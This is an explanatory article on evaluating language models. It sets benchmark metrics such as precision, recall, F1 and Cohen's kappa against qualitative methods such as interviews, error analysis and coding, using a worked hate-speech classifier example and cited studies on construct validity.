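# Qualitative Methods and Benchmark Metrics in the Evaluation of Language Models

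## What are benchmark metrics and qualitative methods?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Two research traditions offer ways to evaluate how well such a program does a given job. Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, relies on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items used to score every model. Human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology, relies more on watching and questioning users and closely analysing what they say and do. According to Heuer and Buschek (2021), in *Methods for the Design and Evaluation of HCI+NLP Systems*, HCI involves a few people directly and deeply, while NLP involves a larger number indirectly, for instance as the annotators who labelled the test items.

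Benchmarks are quick to run and easy to repeat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on them in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement instrument that is particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but cannot meet every evaluation objective.

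### Test sets, reference labels and the confusion matrix

A classification benchmark has a test set of items for the model to sort into classes and a reference label for each item, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. For a task such as spotting hate speech, the reference labels usually come from human annotators, so a "correct" output is one that matches a recorded human judgement. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that a project manager or a paying client often chooses which values the annotators' labels should express.

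An invented example will make the arithmetic concrete. A social media company wants a language model to flag hateful posts. Its test set holds 1,000 posts, and annotators have labelled 200 of them hateful. Classifier A, the model under test, flags 200 posts. Comparing its decisions with the reference labels gives four counts, which together form a confusion matrix:

| | Labelled hateful | Labelled not hateful | Total |
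|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by A** | 150 true positives (TP) | 50 false positives (FP) | 200 |
| **Not flagged by A** | 50 false negatives (FN) | 750 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a harmless post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a hateful post that it misses. A metric turns the table's four counts into one number so that evaluators can rank classifiers. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that no metric can be perfect, because reducing a table to a single number always loses information.

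### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, TP/(TP + FP). Classifier A flagged 200 posts and 150 of them were hateful, so its precision is 0.75. Recall is the share of positive items that the classifier flags, TP/(TP + FN). A flagged 150 of the 200 hateful posts, so its recall is also 0.75.

Either number is easy to push up at the expense of the other. A classifier that flagged every post would have perfect recall and a precision of only 0.20. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower value. For the classifier that flags everything the ordinary average would be 0.60, but F1 is 0.33. Substituting the counts into the harmonic mean and simplifying gives a more convenient form:

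F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For classifier A this is 300 / (300 + 50 + 50) = 0.75. The formula leaves out true negatives, which is why researchers favour F1 when the class of interest is rare. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, counts true negatives too. Classifier A has an accuracy of 0.90, but a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of zero.

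The F1 calculated so far covers only the hateful posts. The same counts give an F1 of about 0.94 for the harmless posts, and evaluators who want a single figure for both classes have to average. Macro-averaging takes the plain mean of the class scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one; for classifier A the result is 0.84. Micro-averaging pools the counts of all classes before calculating F1. When every item has exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy, here 0.90. A paper could therefore report an "F1" of 0.75, 0.84 or 0.90 for the same decisions by classifier A. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the classifier gets 80 of 100 items right. Micro F1 is 80.0%, but macro F1 is 75.7% because the classifier performs poorly on a minority class, where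 its recall is only 50%.

Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Some researchers calculate F1 for each class and average the results, while others average precision and recall across classes and then take the harmonic mean. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, showed that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. They agree for classifier A but differ widely in extreme cases. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier flags all 10 along with 980 harmless ones. The hateful class then has perfect recall but near-zero precision, and the harmless class has perfect precision but near-zero recall. Averaging the two F1 scores gives 0.02, while averaging precision and recall first gives 0.51.

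Readers often cannot tell which formula was used to calculate a published score. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of NLP competitions, and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported that it had trained and tuned its system without knowing that the organisers used a different formula for macro F1. The choice of metric can also determine which system wins. In a 2017 contest on classifying tweet sentiment, the organisers ranked entries by macro-averaged recall, and the system with the highest accuracy finished fifth.

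### Other aggregate scores

Many language model benchmarks do not involve sorting items into classes, and they use other metrics. Accuracy on a set of exam questions is the proportion of right answers. A pass rate is the proportion of tasks on which an automatic check accepts the output, for instance because a program the model wrote runs and gives the expected results. An LLM-judge score is the average of the grades that a second large language model (LLM) gives the outputs. Like F1, these are all aggregate metrics, meaning that a formula combines the marks for individual items into one number for the whole test set. F1 weighs two kinds of error against each other, while the others are mostly plain averages.

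An average score can combine different kinds of variation, as an example in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) shows. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. NIST's researchers fitted a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same question. On the table problems, the models tended to do consistently well or badly on a given question, and results differed more from question to question. On the logic problems, answers to the same question varied more between attempts.

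The same publication distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the particular questions in the test set, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy have a larger margin of error because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score. In the hate-speech example, 0.75 is the accuracy on the 1,000 posts tested, but only an estimate of the accuracy on next month's posts.

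### The qualitative methods of HCI

Qualitative research works mainly with words, actions and images. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) write that its data often come from natural, non-experimental settings and show how people make meaning in their lives. Qualitative research is mainstream in human-computer interaction (HCI). Between 2016 and 2018, it was the primary method in more than a third of the papers at CHI, the field's main conference, and in almost half of those at CSCW, a related conference on cooperative work.

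Seven methods matter most for evaluating language models:

| Method | What the researcher does | Data it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Error reading | Reads the outputs the model got wrong, next to the input and the reference label | The faulty outputs, with notes on what went wrong in each |
| Think-aloud session | Asks someone to voice their thoughts while doing a task with the system | A running commentary tied to particular steps |
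| Interview | Questions one person at length, usually from a prepared guide with room for follow-up | Long answers about experiences and reasons, in the person's own terms |
| Focus group | Leads a discussion among roughly five to ten people | An exchange in which participants react to one another |
| Free-text comments | Adds an open question to a survey or rating form | Short written remarks, often from many people |
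| Observation | Watches people use the system, in person or on a screen recording | Notes on what people do, which may differ from what they report |
| Transcript study | Reads logs of conversations between users and the system | The interaction as it happened, without the user's account of it |

Interviews are the most common qualitative method in user studies. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers research on using language models to come up with ideas. Of the 43 papers with user studies in the review, 34 included qualitative analysis. Of those 34, 25 used interviews and only 5 analysed system logs.

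Qualitative methods differ in how much the researcher's presence affects the data. In *What Are Standards Of Rigor For Qualitative Research?*, Ryan orders data collection methods by how much researchers interact with the people they study. He warns that more interaction brings more reactivity, meaning that people adjust their answers to the person asking. A researcher who reads old transcripts avoids influencing the users but cannot ask them questions.

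The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of method. Ziems and colleagues draw attention to indirect stakeholders, people who never use a system but are still affected by it, such as the patients of a doctor who takes notes with a language model. The direct users of the hate-speech classifier are the company's moderators, and a study that interviewed only them would miss indirect stakeholders such as the targets of hateful posts and people whose harmless posts the company takes down.

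### Qualitative data, qualitative analysis and ratings

The word "qualitative" can describe data or the analysis of data. The anthropologist Bernard (1996) separated the two in a table that crosses types of data with types of analysis. All four combinations occur in the evaluation of classifier A. Calculating F1 from the confusion matrix is quantitative analysis of numbers. Working out what an F1 of 0.75 would mean for a team of moderators is qualitative analysis of a number. Bernard thought statistical work was "puerile" without that step. Reading the 50 missed posts to find what they have in common is qualitative analysis of text. Counting how many of them contain sarcasm is quantitative analysis of text.

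Researchers often count features of text when they study language models. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of 153 CHI papers, describes a study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. The study found that 52% of the answers contained incorrect information and 77% were verbose. These percentages depend on judgements about what each answer contained.

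Rating scales produce quantitative evidence, although they are easy to mistake for qualitative evidence because people supply the ratings. In Ryan's scheme, closed-ended survey questions produce numerical data. If ten moderators each rate an explanation from 1 to 5 for clarity, the result is ten numbers without the reasons behind them. Reiter's *Qualitative evaluation* gives an example of how the format affects what researchers learn. Mengxuan Sun, a doctoral student in Reiter's group, asked people to rate and annotate summaries of medical data written by language models. The participants found specific faults, such as Americanisms, wrong web addresses and misreported laboratory results. Sun also ran three focus groups of about eight people each, mixing patients and caregivers, clinicians, health service IT staff and computer scientists. Those discussions turned to whether patients would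 trust the system at all, and almost all the patients said they would struggle to. The rating exercise had directed people to the researchers' existing questions, and trust was not prominent among them.

Qualitative analysis reduces its material, just as quantitative analysis does. Bernard makes this point against colleagues who felt that avoiding numbers kept them close to their data. An analyst who names themes in a text has reduced people to words chosen by the analyst.

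### Coding, codebooks and thematic analysis

Most qualitative analysis of text begins with coding, which McDonald and colleagues define as examining data and labelling units of text with short descriptions, called codes. An analyst reading the posts that classifier A missed might write "sarcasm" beside one and "slur with altered spelling" beside another. Codes can come from the data, as these do (inductive coding), or from a list drawn up beforehand (deductive coding). Most projects mix the two.

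A codebook is the written list of codes with their definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases. It helps different people apply the codes in the same way, and helps one person apply them consistently over time. Much of the thinking in a codebook goes into the rules for borderline cases. For example, the codebook in the review of CHI papers has one code, "Accessibility & Aging", for work on disabled people and older adults, and another, "Well-being & Health", for work on managing illness. A paper about chronic illness could fit either, so the codebook places it under accessibility if it treats the mismatch between society's design and the person's condition as the problem, and under health if it treats the condition itself as the problem.

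Thematic analysis builds on coding by looking for patterns of meaning across the coded material. Ginsberg, Babbott and Serlachius (2024), in *Exploring Participants' Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods*, present it as a family of related methods. The highly structured ones include what *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* calls coding reliability approaches, in which researchers often fix codes and themes in a codebook early on and check that coders agree. In reflexive thematic analysis, at the less structured end, researchers treat their interpretation as part of the method and develop themes over repeated readings.

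In a simple case, Reiter asked researchers what makes evaluation studies hard to reproduce, gave answers as different as "Small Sample Size" and "Number of subjects is important" the same label, *numberSubjects*, and then looked for the most common labels. Stricter practitioners would call the results topics rather than themes. Ginsberg and colleagues cite a test from Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose 2006 paper made thematic analysis popular. A heading is a topic summary, not a theme, if the analyst could have written it before looking at the data because it merely repeats an interview question. "Ease of use" is a topic summary by this test, while a finding that moderators stop reading the classifier's explanations once they have noticed one confident mistake would count as a theme.

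### Cohen's kappa

Two people who apply the same codebook will not always choose the same code. The simplest measure of their consistency is the percentage of items on which they agree, but that figure flatters them. McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts the concern of the statistician Jacob Cohen that raters who are merely guessing will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

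kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read 100 posts and decide whether each one is sarcastic. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each coder saying yes to 10 of them. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder said yes to 30 posts, so if both had answered at random at that rate, they would both have said yes with probability 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 and both no with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values mean worse than chance.

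Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to grasp in terms of disagreement. These two coders disagreed on 20% of the posts, compared with the 42% expected by chance, so they disagreed a little less than half as often as random coders with the same rates of saying yes. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. Cohen's version uses each coder's own rate of saying yes. A variant that assumes both coders toss a fair coin gives 0.60 for the same data. Krippendorff's alpha, another common coefficient, uses the coders' combined rate with a small correction for sample size, and gives about 0.53 here.

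No mathematical rule determines whether 0.52 is good enough. A widely cited 1977 scale by Landis and Koch labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but McDonald and colleagues note that Landis and Koch themselves called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". Qualitative researchers also dispute whether they should measure agreement at all.

Kappa and F1 are more closely related than their separate origins suggest. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that F1 equals the proportion of positive agreement, which measures how far two raters agree on the items either of them marks positive. For the two coders above, it is 40 / (40 + 10 + 10), or 0.67. Treating classifier A as one rater and the reference labels as the other gives the familiar F1 of 0.75 and a kappa of 0.69. An F1 score on hate speech in this sense measures agreement between a model and the people who labelled the posts.

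## What can an F1 score hide?

Two classifiers with the same F1 can behave very differently. The score doesn't show whether a classifier makes more false positives or false negatives, or whose posts it misclassifies. It also assumes the reference labels are correct and doesn't measure how much each error harms the people who rely on the output.

### The mix of errors

Classifier B runs on the same 1,000 posts as classifier A but flags more freely:

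| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught (TP) | 150 | 180 |
| Hateful posts missed (FN) | 50 | 20 |
| Harmless posts flagged (FP) | 50 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the company switched from A to B, it would catch 30 more hateful posts and wrongly flag 50 more harmless ones. F1 would stay the same, because at this score three extra catches offset five extra wrongful flags. Nobody at the company chose that rate, and it changes with the score. For a fixed test set, one more catch offsets (2/F1 − 1) more wrongful flags, which is 3 when F1 is 0.5 and about 1.2 when F1 is 0.9.

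A performance measure should match the purpose of the classifier, argue Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*. They found that many publications give no reason for using F1, or say only that it is common in their field. The measure goes back to a 1979 book on information retrieval by Van Rijsbergen, who included a weight, β, for how much more a user cares about recall than precision:

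F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

F1 sets β to 1. B scores 0.83 with β at 2, which favours recall, and 0.68 with β at 0.5, which favours precision. A scores 0.75 at both settings because its precision and recall are equal.

F1 also depends on how common hateful posts are in the test set, so the ranking of two classifiers can change even when their behavior doesn't. Hateful posts make up 20% of this test set, and A and B tie. On a live platform the share might be 1%. Suppose each classifier keeps its recall and its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts it flags (6.25% for A and 12.5% for B). Among 100,000 posts with 1,000 hateful ones, A would catch 750 and wrongly flag almost 6,200, so its F1 would drop to 0.19. B's would drop to 0.13. If half the posts were hateful, B would score 0.89 and A 0.83.

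*What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) shows more generally that ranking by F1 comes closer to ranking by precision alone as the class of interest gets rarer. It defines the best compromise as the ranking equally far from the precision and recall rankings, measured in swaps of neighbouring entries. For a medical imaging contest with 16 entries, changing the F-score's β, which is 1 for F1, produced 44 different rankings, and the best compromise had a β of about 0.43.

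Commercial products show the same divergence. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five moderation services in 2024. These are their results for three of the services on a collection of social media posts that contains a lot of indirect hate speech:

| Service | F1 | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 63.4% | 50% | 22% |
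| Microsoft | 62.7% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 65.9% | 9% | 53% |

The F1 scores differ by about three points, but Google's service flagged half of the harmless posts and OpenAI's missed half of the hateful ones. The published scores look like averages over the two classes. Half the test posts were hateful, so the error rates imply F1 scores for the hateful class alone of about 0.68 for Google and 0.60 for OpenAI, which would put Google ahead instead of OpenAI.

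### Where the errors fall

Suppose classifier C has the same confusion matrix as A, but 40 of its 50 false positives come from one group, such as people who write in a particular dialect. If that group wrote 100 of the 800 harmless posts, C wrongly flags 40% of the group's harmless posts and 1.4% of everyone else's. F1 and every other metric that uses only the four counts are the same for A and C.

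Errors can also be concentrated in texts about a particular group. In another test by Hartmann and colleagues, which used partly machine-written statements, Google's service flagged 39% of the harmless texts overall. The test set included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. The service flagged 385 of these, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Medical researchers call a related problem hidden stratification, where the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

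Evaluators can calculate F1 separately for each group, but only if someone has defined the group and recorded which items belong to it. A company that breaks its results down by religion and gender will not notice that C penalises a dialect. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter for a model's performance.

Software can search for such groups, a task known as slice finding, but people still have to check the results. For toxic comments, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) used a program to propose errors that might belong together and an annotator's judgements to confirm whether they did. On several groups, the method reached competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available labels for group membership. People had already defined the groups in that test, so the method could be scored. In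 an open-ended search, a program that tries thousands of combinations of features will also find some with high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists combinations with error rates as high as 95% and treats them as unconfirmed candidates.

Even a comparison between well-defined groups can mislead if the groups' test items differ. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) addresses this problem by using HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech detectors. HateCheck includes 421 sentence templates, each in seven versions that are identical except for the group they mention. Wang and Song tested four language models from Chinese developers, and all four had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall on hateful and on harmless items) above 0.95.

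When hateful sentences differed only in the group they targeted, the model Hy4 Preview missed those about women more often than those about the other six groups, by 8.3 percentage points on average. For DeepSeek Flash, the gap was 4.4 points. HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic, but adding that definition to the instructions did not produce a statistically significant improvement for either model.

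A third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless items about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Most of this excess came from reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. They made up eight of the model's 13 false positives about Black people, and HateCheck includes them for only some groups. When the sentences were the same for every group, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. The model does handle reclaimed slurs badly, but the raw group scores made this look like a general tendency to flag any mention of Black people. Template sentences are simpler than real posts, so these gaps may be a different size on a live platform.

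### Wrong reference labels and wrong judges

An F1 score counts every mismatch with the reference label as the classifier's mistake. Suppose 20 of A's 50 false positives were hateful posts that annotators had mislabelled. Correcting those labels would give A 170 true positives, 30 false positives and 50 false negatives, and would raise its F1 from 0.75 to 0.81 without any change to the classifier.

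Researchers in one study read the apparent failures and found that most had other causes. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe "features", patterns of activity inside a model that respond to particular kinds of text. A good description might be "city names". The reference descriptions came from an automated process in which another language model looked at text that activated each feature. An LLM judge then compared each new description with the reference and scored it from 0 to 1.

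The researchers read 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and sorted them by what had gone wrong:

| Source of the zero score | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong, vague or ambiguous reference description | 43.5% |
| Genuine error by the model under test | 27.7% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the LLM judge | 11% |

In one case the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The reference label for it was technical terms about computation. The model under test correctly described it as phrases that mark a comparison or contrast, but the judge gave this answer zero because it did not match the reference.

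Li and colleagues give the 27.7% figure as 27% in a chart caption. They also class the rarely active features as errors by the model, though excusable ones. Together, the two categories of model error account for a little under half of the cases.

The researchers conclude that automated scores may understate how well their models perform. However, they read only outputs that scored zero, and rechecking those can only raise a score. A judge that rejects good answers may also accept bad ones, and finding those would require reading a sample of high-scoring outputs too. Similarly, rereading classifier A's 100 errors would uncover hateful posts that annotators had labelled harmless, but not the posts among its 150 true positives that they had wrongly labelled hateful.

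References written by people can be wrong as well, as reviewers discovered when they found faulty translations in a multilingual maths benchmark.

### What an error is worth to its user

Even with perfect labels, the four counts do not show how much an error matters. Northeastern University's *Beyond Accuracy* describes a classifier that researchers built for Pregnancy Justice, a US legal advocacy organisation that tracks criminal cases against people over their pregnancies, pregnancy losses or births. The Counterdata Network, which helps groups monitor human rights violations through online news, collects articles by location and keyword. The classifier then scores each article for relevance. Every week, Pregnancy Justice staff review the selected articles and mark them as relevant or not.

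The first version went into use in November 2024. When the developers analysed the reviews, they reported a "false-positive rate" of nearly 40%, meaning that two in every five articles they had sent were irrelevant. By the usual definitions, that is a precision of about 0.6, and the false-positive rate is the share of all irrelevant articles that the classifier let through.

The developers tried three remedies. Retraining the classifier on the reviewers' labels worked well, because the new data included words such as "midwives" that were common in real news coverage but missing from the original training articles. The developers report that retraining cut the false-positive rate from 55% to 10%, though their results table gives 12% for the retrained model. They don't explain this discrepancy or how the 55% relates to the earlier figure of nearly 40%, but the improvement was large on any of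 these figures.

They also tried more complex language models in place of the original method, which weighs words by how distinctive they are. The best of these reached 7%, but they took at least 31 times as long to run. Developers and users agreed that the small gain did not justify the extra computing and its environmental impact.

The third remedy was a stricter threshold. The classifier gives each article a score between 0 and 1, and originally selected those above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8 removed more irrelevant articles but also some relevant ones. When the developers presented this trade-off to Pregnancy Justice, the staff said they wanted the false positives, because articles about related policy debates and criminal justice issues helped them understand the wider context of the cases they tracked.

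The developers had treated these articles as errors to eliminate, and they could not have corrected that view with any calculation on the confusion matrix. The case is limited evidence because it rests on the developers' account of what one organisation said and does not establish how many irrelevant articles the staff would accept. The articles had also passed a filter for location and keywords, so even the false positives were probably close to the subject.

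A false positive does little harm if the social media company's system only sends the post to a human moderator, and much more if the system deletes the post automatically. The choice between A and B depends on how that harm compares with the harm of missing a hateful post. If a missed hateful post does five times as much harm as a wrongful flag, A's errors add up to 300 units of harm and B's to 200. If the two do equal harm, the totals are 100 for A and 120 for B. The company has to ask moderators and users how the errors affect them before it can tell which classifier is better.

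### Construct validity

All these problems concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Psychologists have long asked about the construct validity of their own tests. Intelligence, reasoning and hate speech are all constructs, because nobody can observe them directly.

Results on HateCheck show how a disagreement about what counts as hate speech can look like a set of errors. All four of Wang and Song's models got the same 26 test cases wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about three. In 24 of the 26 cases, the text abused an individual or attacked a target that is not a protected group, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such texts as not hateful, while the models classified them as hate speech. A platform that bans all personal abuse would count the models' answers as correct.

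The largest review of the subject is by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. A team of 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The main findings were:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
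- Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% presented evidence that their benchmark was valid.

The third finding matters even for a simple score. Classifier A's recall of 0.75 was measured on 200 hateful posts, so its 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way. A reader who isn't given that margin could easily mistake a chance difference between two models for progress.

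The review has weaknesses of its own, which the team acknowledges. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and in most cases a single expert did the main assessment of each paper. The team first used a language model to discard irrelevant papers and reports an F1 of 84% for this step on a sample of 50. F1 alone does not show how many relevant papers this step discarded, which is the number that matters for screening.

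Bean and colleagues recommend error analysis as a check on validity. If a model's failures on a reasoning benchmark are failures of reasoning, the benchmark is probably measuring the right thing. If many of them come from misread instructions or wrongly formatted answers, the score partly measures something else. They apply this to GSM8K, a popular set of primary school maths problems that require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. GSM8K's creators published no error analysis that might have separated the three. Bean and colleagues still consider the benchmark a generally valid test of primary school maths, but they object to treating a high score as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

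Comparing models' scores across benchmarks is a statistical check on what the benchmarks measure. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), different tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly if they measure the same ability, and should agree less with tests of other abilities. However, agreement between tests does not show that they predict anything about real use. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) warns against inferring that a model has a doctor's expertise from a high score on medical exam questions, and researchers have found a gap between models' medical test scores and the outcomes of people who consult those models.

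### The case for aggregate metrics

Once a test set exists, calculating F1 takes very little work. A team can repeat the calculation after every change to a model, and anyone with the same outputs and labels will get the same result. Shared tests also let people compare models they did not build. In *DICE*, Shrivastava (2025) criticises current benchmarks but accepts that this kind of standardised comparison serves both developers and users.

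A model's rank against other models seems to carry over to new datasets better than its exact score does. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in image recognition. According to the Max Planck Institute's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, and trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. Accuracy generally changes from one dataset to another, but the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

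This defence applies less clearly to language models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data, and companies train their language models on different collections of text. The reversals between A and B also show that F1 rankings can change when only the proportion of hateful posts changes.

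Aggregate metrics also keep memorable examples from misleading evaluators. Suppose a manager sees three vicious threats that classifier B missed and none that A missed. The manager may well choose A, even though it misses 50 hateful posts and B misses 20. A count gives every post the same weight, however shocking it is. Counting can also reveal patterns too faint for a reader to notice. Hy4 Preview recognised most of the hateful sentences about women, and someone who read a few dozen of its decisions could easily have noticed nothing unusual. Wang and Song found the gap by counting errors across 325 hateful templates.

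## How are error cases read, categorised and counted?

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, define error analysis as identifying and categorising a model's errors, then reporting statistics on the categories. Their guide is about natural language generation (NLG), in which programs write text, but most of its steps also apply to classifiers. Many papers instead print a few hand-picked failures, which show that a kind of error exists but not how often it occurs.

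For years, few researchers did the full analysis. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had planned to build a general taxonomy of NLG errors from papers at the field's own conferences, and gave up because so few papers described any. They counted error analyses instead, considering only papers that presented a system for producing text:

| Conference year | Suitable papers | Papers with an error analysis |
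|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 | 0 (0%) |
| 2015 | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| 2020 | 35 | 4 (11%) |

Of these 71 papers, 42 did not mention a single error in the system's output.

*Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, cites a later figure of about 23% from *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). That figure covers papers from three conferences in 2021, two of them much broader than the NLG meetings, so the rise from 11% may partly reflect the different mix of papers. Automatic metrics remained far more common. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues found in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) that 98 of 102 papers from 2023 that evaluated a text-generation system used automatic metrics, while 59 used human evaluation of any kind.

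The follow-up also asked researchers what hindered them from doing error analysis. Of the 37 who answered the question, 25 had done one. Their main complaint was a lack of resources, chiefly time but also tools and annotators. One respondent considered error analysis unnecessary for publishing a paper but standard procedure in industry.

### Expectations and the choice of sample

Van Miltenburg and colleagues advise researchers to write down their goal and the errors they expect before reading any outputs, because both can lead a reader to overlook everything else. If the social media company expects classifier A to miss sarcasm, its analysts will be quick to see sarcasm. Written notes let others judge how far that expectation shaped the result.

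Next, the analysts choose which outputs to read. Their choice determines what they can infer:

| Sample | Example for classifier A | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40 wrongly flagged posts, drawn by lot | Each category's approximate share of all wrongful flags | Rare kinds of error, which a small sample can miss |
| Difficult inputs | 200 posts that contain a quoted slur | How often A fails on such posts | How common such posts are on the platform |
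| Selected by score | The harmless posts that A rated most hateful | What A's most confident mistakes have in common | What its ordinary mistakes look like |

Van Miltenburg and colleagues consider random selection the least biased, but looking for hard or low-rated cases can be more efficient because the analyst reads fewer good outputs. For an error analysis in *Neural Data-to-Text Generation Based on Small Datasets* (2022), seven language experts examined the 15 texts that people had rated lowest for each combination of system and dataset, 180 texts in all. Such a sample can help explain the low ratings, but its error frequencies apply only to the lowest-rated texts, and a small flaw in all of a system's output might hardly stand out.

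Evaluators should ideally use a statistical calculation to decide how many outputs to analyse, but they often choose a number that fits their budget. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) looked at ten published analyses and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, frequently less than 5% of the model's errors. The sample should also exclude outputs that developers studied while building the system, since they have probably already fixed those errors.

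Before coding begins, someone shuffles the outputs and removes any sign of which system produced each one. An analyst who knows that an output came from the company's preferred classifier may judge its borderline mistakes more leniently. For the same reason, van Miltenburg and colleagues prefer annotators who are independent of the people reporting the study. Ideally, at least two of them annotate every error so that disagreements can be seen.

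### From notes to a codebook

In the first reading, called open coding, the analyst writes a short note on what is wrong with each output, without a preset list of categories. Notes on A's wrongful flags might include "repeats a slur someone shouted at her, upset about it", "shares a racist headline to criticise it" and "friends insulting each other". With longer outputs, the analyst also has to decide what counts as one error. If a summary sentence contains two wrong numbers, an annotator who marks words will count two errors and one who marks sentences will count one.

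The analyst then groups similar notes into categories, which form the failure taxonomy. The notes on the slur and the headline can go together under "quotes abuse to condemn it", while the note on the friends needs its own category. Analysts can also code deductively, starting from a theory. One research team based its categories for faulty chatbot replies on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which set out what cooperative speakers expect of each other. Other analysts adapt an existing taxonomy by adding, removing or merging categories. This makes results easier to compare across studies but risks forcing new errors into old categories.

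A codebook gives instructions for assigning errors to the categories in the taxonomy. For the quotation category, it might require that the post repeat someone else's hateful words and that the poster's own words reject them. It also has to assign borderline cases to a category, such as a post that repeats a slur without comment. It needs an "Other" category and one for apparent errors where the model's output turns out to be correct, such as when a post's reference label is wrong.

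A short category name is rarely clear enough for others to reproduce the category. Wu and colleagues asked ten people who had built question-answering models to reproduce a published error category called "imprecise answer boundaries", which covers answers that begin or end in the wrong place. The participants were highly confident that they had matched the original, but their versions covered from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors.

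Once the codebook is stable, analysts apply it to outputs that were not used to write it. Categories built from one batch of errors will fit that batch, but a new batch can reveal gaps, usually because many errors end up in "Other" or coders keep disagreeing about the same rule. Van Miltenburg and colleagues expect several pilot rounds before the guidelines work.

In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) evaluated language models' answers to the public's questions about computer security. They used a codebook to rate each answer on accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness. A thorough answer had to cover everything in the authoritative sources they had chosen for the question. For questions about a specific product, the official documentation was the only source.

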